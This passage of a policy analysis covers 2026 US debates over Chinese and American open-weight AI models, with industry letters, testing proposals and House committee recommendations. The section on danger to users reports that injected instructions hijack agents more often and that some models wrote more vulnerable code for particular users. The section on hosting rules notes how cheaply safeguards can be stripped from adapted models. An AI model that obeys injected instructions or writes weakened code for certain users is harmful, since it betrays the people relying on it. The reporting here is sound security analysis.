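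Benchmarks tend to make an attack look easier than it is. K3 completed UK AISI's 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, but the network had deliberate weaknesses, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems if someone had already given it access. Many real businesses have systems like that, though the best-protected ones do not.

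There is less evidence of actual harm. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, June 2026) reported that the security firms Graphistry and Semgrep had found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities, but these were benchmark results rather than attacks. The House committees describe a real case in South Korea, where an attacker breached several of the largest banks and other financial institutions within days in late September and early October. According to public reports that the committees cite, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model.

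If those reports are right, the fear of misuse has some basis. They also give some support to the claim that an American limit would be futile, because the attacker had a Chinese model that the limit would not have taken away. But they don't show what the same attacker could have done with an American model several months more advanced.

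## How the argument changed when the proposed limits fell on Chinese models

Until 2026, the dispute was mainly about what American developers could publish. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16 of that year, officials in Washington began to consider limits on what Americans could do with Chinese weights. Many of the companies that had opposed limits on American releases opposed these too, but they needed new reasons, because a ban on Chinese weights in the United States would not push anyone there toward using them.

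In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 asked lawmakers not to endanger an American lead. By 2026, China led in open weights, and opponents of limits were asking for the government's help in winning the lead back.

### The measures under discussion

Rogin and Frankel report that Moonshot's K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, six points above the previous open-weight leader, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. On July 22, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model to build K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote the same day that "open source is not open season on American IP". He threatened to sanction companies that copied American models on an industrial scale and to place them on the Entity List. Officials were also considering restrictions on American companies' access to Chinese open models.

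These measures would have had different effects on someone who wanted to use K3. The Entity List names foreign organizations to which Americans may not export controlled goods without a license. It limits what a Chinese company can buy but doesn't stop Americans from downloading its models. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in when the model's developer, Zhipu (Z.ai), was already on the list. Treasury sanctions could go further by forbidding payments to Moonshot, which would have ended its talks with American cloud companies about sharing revenue. But the exemption in sanctions law for informational materials might still have protected a free download. Only a ban on use would clearly have applied to a startup running K3 on its own machines.

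The administration was divided. Rogin and Frankel's sources said that Bessent and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, favored a harsher approach, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was more sympathetic to keeping Chinese models available. Officials who opposed a crackdown said it would make American developers less competitive and cede the market in the rest of the world to Beijing.

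The first half of that objection is easier to defend than the second. A ban on use would hurt Americans who build products on Chinese weights, but American developers could still publish their own models for users in Jakarta or Nairobi. The United States would lose foreign customers mainly if American products became worse or more expensive without Chinese models.

Rogin and Frankel also suggest a financial motive for Bessent's position. AI-related shares produced roughly 80 percent of the American stock market's gains in 2025, so cheap Chinese competition for OpenAI or Anthropic could hurt the whole market. That would be a reason to protect the closed developers' revenue even if K3 were safe. Shepard and Eastland report that Beijing warned on July 27 that it would retaliate for any penalties on Chinese AI companies.

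### The two letters

Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies signed the startups' letter of July 22. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* quotes the letter's main argument, that denying startups access to foreign models would "function as a tax on intelligence" while their foreign competitors could still use every model. This reverses the substitution argument of 2024. The startups feared that a company in Ohio would have to pay for a closed American model while its rival in Berlin ran K3 cheaply.

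According to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026), Harry Godfrey, who directs the Little Tech Association, called a ban "an existential threat to hundreds of companies". But he was describing companies that used open models from all over the world. They could still have used American and European models under a ban on Chinese weights alone, so his warning holds only for companies that could not replace the Chinese models.

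Nvidia organized the industry letter, which came out on July 24. Although Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that K3's debut prompted it, the letter never mentions China. Microsoft and its co-signatories defend open weights in general, as a source of competition and a way for customers to control their own data. They ask the government for shared datasets and evaluation tools, and for computing power for startups and researchers. They also oppose "premature restrictions on open models" without saying whose.

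That wording suited companies with different interests. Meta publishes weights, DoorDash uses Chinese ones, Together AI and Fireworks host them for paying customers, and Nvidia sells chips to nearly everybody. The letter had 77 signatories when Anthropic replied, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, and the list eventually passed 200. OpenAI signed even though its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had recently warned of "full AI communism". The Atlantic Council compares his warning with a remark by Microsoft's chief executive in 2000 that Linux had "the characteristics of communism".

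The letter's title is about American AI leadership, but the letter would also protect American companies' access to Chinese models. If premise 5 is right that China gains something important whenever a business builds on Chinese weights, then DoorDash's use of them is part of the problem. The signatories could answer that Chinese weights are a useful stopgap until American ones improve, but they do not discuss this.

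### Amodei's reply

Anthropic was the most prominent company that had not signed. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, accused it of lobbying to hamper Chinese competitors. On July 27, Dario Amodei replied in a statement published by Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good".

Amodei's argument against a ban on business use resembles the futility claim. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* quotes him as writing that such a ban would achieve little "because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". A thief would download K3 anyway, while a law firm would obey the ban and buy a closed model. Amodei added that the ban would protect American AI companies from competition. Anthropic would have been one of the main beneficiaries,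 so his opposition to the ban deserves more trust than his usual request for chip controls, which would also hold back his competitors.

The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* describes where he disagreed with the industry letter. He accepted that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, at least for some uses, but rejected the claims that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access to AI favors defenders. His example was biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while building a defense would take several years at best.

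Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, instead of a ban. Representative Ro Khanna told Rogin and Frankel that it would be "wrong to just ban the models" and that a federal agency should test every model for safety, privacy and resistance to cyberattacks. Senator Mark Warner called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models. Bessent, who favored punishing Chinese companies, also helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would vet models generally, with advice from industry.

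Sacks ridiculed Amodei's approach as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driver's licenses. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Sacks's comparison is about delay and bureaucracy, which would be a problem even if every country imposed the same test. The China argument is a separate complaint, that only one side would face the delay.

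### Who would limit what

The positions are easier to compare by what each would limit than by whether its supporters are "for" or "against" open source:

| What they would limit | Who holds the position | What they need from the original premises |
|---|---|---|
| American release only | None of the main participants in July | Premise 6 must be false, at least for some months |
| American use of Chinese weights | Some administration officials, and the House committees for sensitive uses | Premises 3, 4 and 5 |
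| Both, through common testing | Amodei, Khanna | Premise 6 must be false, and American law must be able to reach Chinese models |
| Neither | The startups, Microsoft and its co-signatories | Premises 2 to 5 against limits on release, and mainly premise 3 against limits on use |

Senator Josh Hawley's bill does not fit neatly into the table, because it would ban American exports and Chinese imports alike without testing anything.

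Supporters of limits on Chinese weights now rely on three premises that opponents of limits on American weights used in 2024. They say Chinese models are good (premise 3), Americans are moving to them (premise 4), and this gives Beijing something valuable (premise 5). They don't need premise 2, because their proposed limits wouldn't restrict what American developers release.

The companies that oppose these limits still need premise 3, since losing Chinese models would hardly matter if the models were bad. But premise 5 now weakens their case, because the more China gains when Americans use its weights, the stronger the case for stopping that use. The companies must also claim that no American replacement is as good, which nobody had to claim in 2024. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, wrote in November that Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab had published open-weight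 models but that these were "just not as good as the Chinese ones". If a later American release were as good, a ban would hurt startups much less, and the argument against it would be much weaker.

The demand for help with American open models also rests on premises 3 to 5, but it doesn't need premise 2. If China leads because American companies chose not to publish, Washington could pay for more American releases and still require tests before each one. An argument for subsidies based on China's lead is therefore not, by itself, a reason to reject a safety rule.

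### When the danger is to the user

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Rogin and Frankel that the problem with Chinese open-source models is "not that they're open-source" but "that they're Chinese". He was worried that a model might harm the organization that runs it, which is a different danger from a criminal misusing it.

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* collects some of the evidence of security weaknesses in Chinese models. In a 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that an outsider's hidden instructions were on average 12 times more likely to hijack agents built on DeepSeek's models than agents built on two closed American models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so the weakness did not come from openness itself. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1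 was up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects such as Tibet. In June 2026, the contractor Booz Allen reported that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government.

The last two results are the most worrying, because an ordinary test would miss a flaw that appears only for certain users. They do not prove sabotage, since a model can pick up strange associations from its training text without anybody intending it. The institute itself says there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor in a model. The two DeepSeek findings date from 2025 and show little about K3. Uren found the House committees' account of the security risks "a bit handwavy", because hidden flaws are possible in any AI system.

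Still, this danger supports a narrow limit on government use, to which the futility claim does not apply. If the Treasury stops using Qwen to write its software, it is safe from Qwen's flaws even if the rest of the world keeps using the model. A rule against downloading K3 fails when criminals ignore it, but a government department can follow its own purchasing rules. That is why restrictions on federal use have attracted bipartisan support. A bill to block Chinese AI from federal agencies had sponsors from both parties as early as June 2025, according to Associated Press' *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies* (2025).

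### A test for Americans only

A mandatory test that applied only to American developers would revive the 2024 argument in a stronger form. Meta would have to test its next model before publishing the weights, and might have to withhold them if the results were bad, while Moonshot could publish whenever it liked. An American startup could lawfully download Moonshot's model the same day it was published, so the objection would apply in the United States as well as abroad.

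China now has the good substitutes that this objection depended on in 2024. By Tunguz's count, the leading ones were only seven weeks old on average, so an American model that spent three months in testing would be older at release than many of its rivals. The delay might still be worthwhile if testing stopped a release more dangerous than anything available from China, but for ordinary models it would mostly be a handicap.

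The size of the handicap depends on what the law requires. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on July 23, would make companies that train frontier models publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents, and submit to review by independent verifiers. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes these duties but mentions no power to stop a release. A developer that can release a model during the review loses little time. If developers had to wait for the verifier's approval, the bill would be much closer to licensing.

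### A test for every model offered in America

Amodei and Khanna avoid the unfairness by proposing to test models from every country. American courts would have as little power over a Chinese developer as under SB 1047. A law could therefore place the duty on the American companies that host models for customers, such as Amazon, Together AI and Fireworks. MacCarthy's risk review would rely on similar companies.

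Open weights make this testing easier, because a host has the complete model and can test it or hand it to a government laboratory without Moonshot's help. Government evaluators have already tested K3, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. But the rule would have to rely on tests of the model itself. If it also required records of how the developer had trained the model, a Chinese company might refuse to supply them, and the common test would in effect ban Chinese models.

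If the test takes three months, an American developer that finishes a model on January 1 may publish it on April 1. If a Chinese developer posts an equally good model on February 1, American hosts may offer it from May 1. A business in Ohio that relies on a hosting company gets the American model a month before the Chinese one, so the test has not driven it to the Chinese one. A business in Jakarta can use the Chinese model from February 1, two months before it can use the American one. Testing at the point of hosting therefore answers the objection for most American customers but not for foreign ones.

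An American model that failed testing would also stay private, whereas anyone could still download a Chinese model that failed, even though it would lose its American hosts. Losing those hosts would hinder misuse of a model as large as K3, but not of one that runs on a laptop. Free Press Journal's *'Anthropic Has Never Advocated For A Ban On Open-Weights Models'* reports that Amodei himself said testing would need support from other countries, including China, to be fully effective.

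A hosting rule would also have to address questions that the Atlantic Council raises about a ban, such as how to treat an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, a startup that improves one, or somebody in Europe who hosts the improved version. Requiring a new test for every adapted version would put the cost on companies like Anysphere that adapt Chinese weights. But if adapted versions were exempt, a host could pass the test with the original model and then offer a version without its safeguards. Requiring new tests only for adaptations above a cost threshold like SB 1047's would not prevent this, because removing safeguards is so cheap.

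### Building an American alternative

Three proposals from the autumn of 2026 try to increase the supply of American open models.

Representative Gabe Evans's Open-Source AI Leadership Act is the mildest proposal. He introduced it on August 27, and a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee passed it on September 1. According to *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026), the Commerce Department would look for barriers to the use of American open models and develop policies to help them compete. It would also assess leading models from "foreign adversaries" for risks such as censorship, data security and help with weapons, and publish comparisons of their cost, performance and adoption with those of American models. The summary includes no promise of money or computing power, and the bill would not limit anyone's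 release or use of weights.

In *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times accused the bill's supporters of "blatant double standards" because the bill would publicize only the risks of foreign models. The newspaper has an obvious interest in the matter, but this is a real weakness in the bill. Businesses could judge the findings better if the department put American and Chinese models through the same safety tests. The results would also provide some of the missing evidence on whether American open weights are safer.

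The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China went further in their report of November 20, which makes 12 recommendations. The chairmen compare Chinese models with telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress was warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap, and the government later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that an AI model could be harder to remove because companies adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. But Moonshot cannot change a model after someone downloads it, unlike a supplier of network equipment, which can send updates.

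According to Yeni Şafak, the committees want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on them. Under the rule for contractors, a company that writes software for the government might have to find out whether its programming tools contain a Chinese base model, which the tools' makers might not disclose. But the committees did not recommend a general ban on Chinese weights for private businesses. Their chairmen had already promised "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications" in a July letter to DoorDash, which the House Homeland Security Committee published.

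The report proposes a national initiative to support the supply of American models. It would give qualified developers public computing power and shared testing facilities, with federal agencies as reliable customers. The report also suggests a government competition like those DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs to speed up new technology. Its most surprising proposal is "lawful access to American frontier models for training". Uren reads this as a framework for domestic distillation, which would let developers of American open models train on the answers of systems such as Claude.

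Distilling Claude would help a small American developer for the same reason it helps Chinese ones. It would also put some of Claude's abilities into weights that Moonshot could download, while the same report recommends that Washington punish Chinese companies for extracting those abilities from Claude directly. The two recommendations are compatible if the government lets developers distill only abilities already common in Chinese models, or only models no longer at the frontier. Anthropic and OpenAI would probably object even then, because their models would be used to train cheaper competitors.

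The Manhattan Institute proposes a trade instead. American AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against theft and distillation. Under the proposal, a company that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after each version passed an independent risk evaluation.

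The schedule is meant to reduce uncertainty about future releases, which more computing power would not do. A business that builds on gpt-oss cannot know whether OpenAI will ever publish a successor, whereas Chinese releases come regularly. The institute also identifies American licenses as an obstacle. Among releases with more than 20 billion parameters, 81 percent of Chinese models carried one of two standard licenses that allow almost any use, compared with 29 percent of American models.

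Companies might not accept the trade. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about distillation in 2026 without the protection, which suggests that they may not need it badly enough to give away capable models. The released models would also have to be fairly new, because Chinese open weights were less than a year behind the best closed models. A company that published its models a year late would be offering something weaker than what users could already get from China. Publishing sooner would cost it more revenue and give defenders less time. The institute concedes that few models may be strong enough to compete, safe enough to publish and harmless to their developers' business.

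Even so, the China argument is hard to use against the proposal. The proposal makes an evaluation part of a deal that would increase American releases, so premise 2 would be false in this case. Companies that dislike the deal could decline it and decide whether to publish, as they do now.

### What Washington had decided by December

By early December 2026, the federal government had not banned private businesses from using Chinese weights, and no federal law limited the publication of American ones. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in mid-October that the administration had not carried out its threat to put Chinese developers on the Entity List over distillation. On November 23, the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian companies to the list, including the data center company Megaspeed, but over a dispute about chips.

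| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Order keeping DeepSeek out of federal civilian systems | In force, public since October |
| Limits on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips | In force since November |
| Voluntary security review of frontier models | Completed by August 1, according to a White House official who gave no details |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Passed by a House subcommittee, with no later vote apparent |
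| FRONTIER Act | Before a House committee while Trahan revises it |
| The House committees' 12 recommendations | Proposed |
| Antitrust protection in exchange for scheduled releases | Proposed |

The broadest binding measure concerned hardware. On November 16, Commerce issued rules to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted American chips through data centers in other countries (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). American exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The rules also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, ending doubt about its status (The Legal 500, *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips*, 2026).

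The China argument gives little reason to oppose this rule, because the rule leaves American developers free to publish models and American startups free to download them, and it may reduce the number of strong models that Chinese developers can train. The rule's costs fall on chipmakers and foreign data centers. Lawmakers were trying to add stricter chip limits to the annual defense bill.

Some companies may move away from Chinese models even if no law requires it. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told the House committees it would "explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". SpaceX, which signed the industry letter, bought Cursor in August. It develops its own Grok models, so Cursor has an alternative that most startups lack.

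Democrats won both chambers in November, so the two Republicans who led the House inquiry will lose their chairmanships. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress convenes in January will have to start again. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to preserve stricter state laws and to require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. She might advance it without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to the changes.
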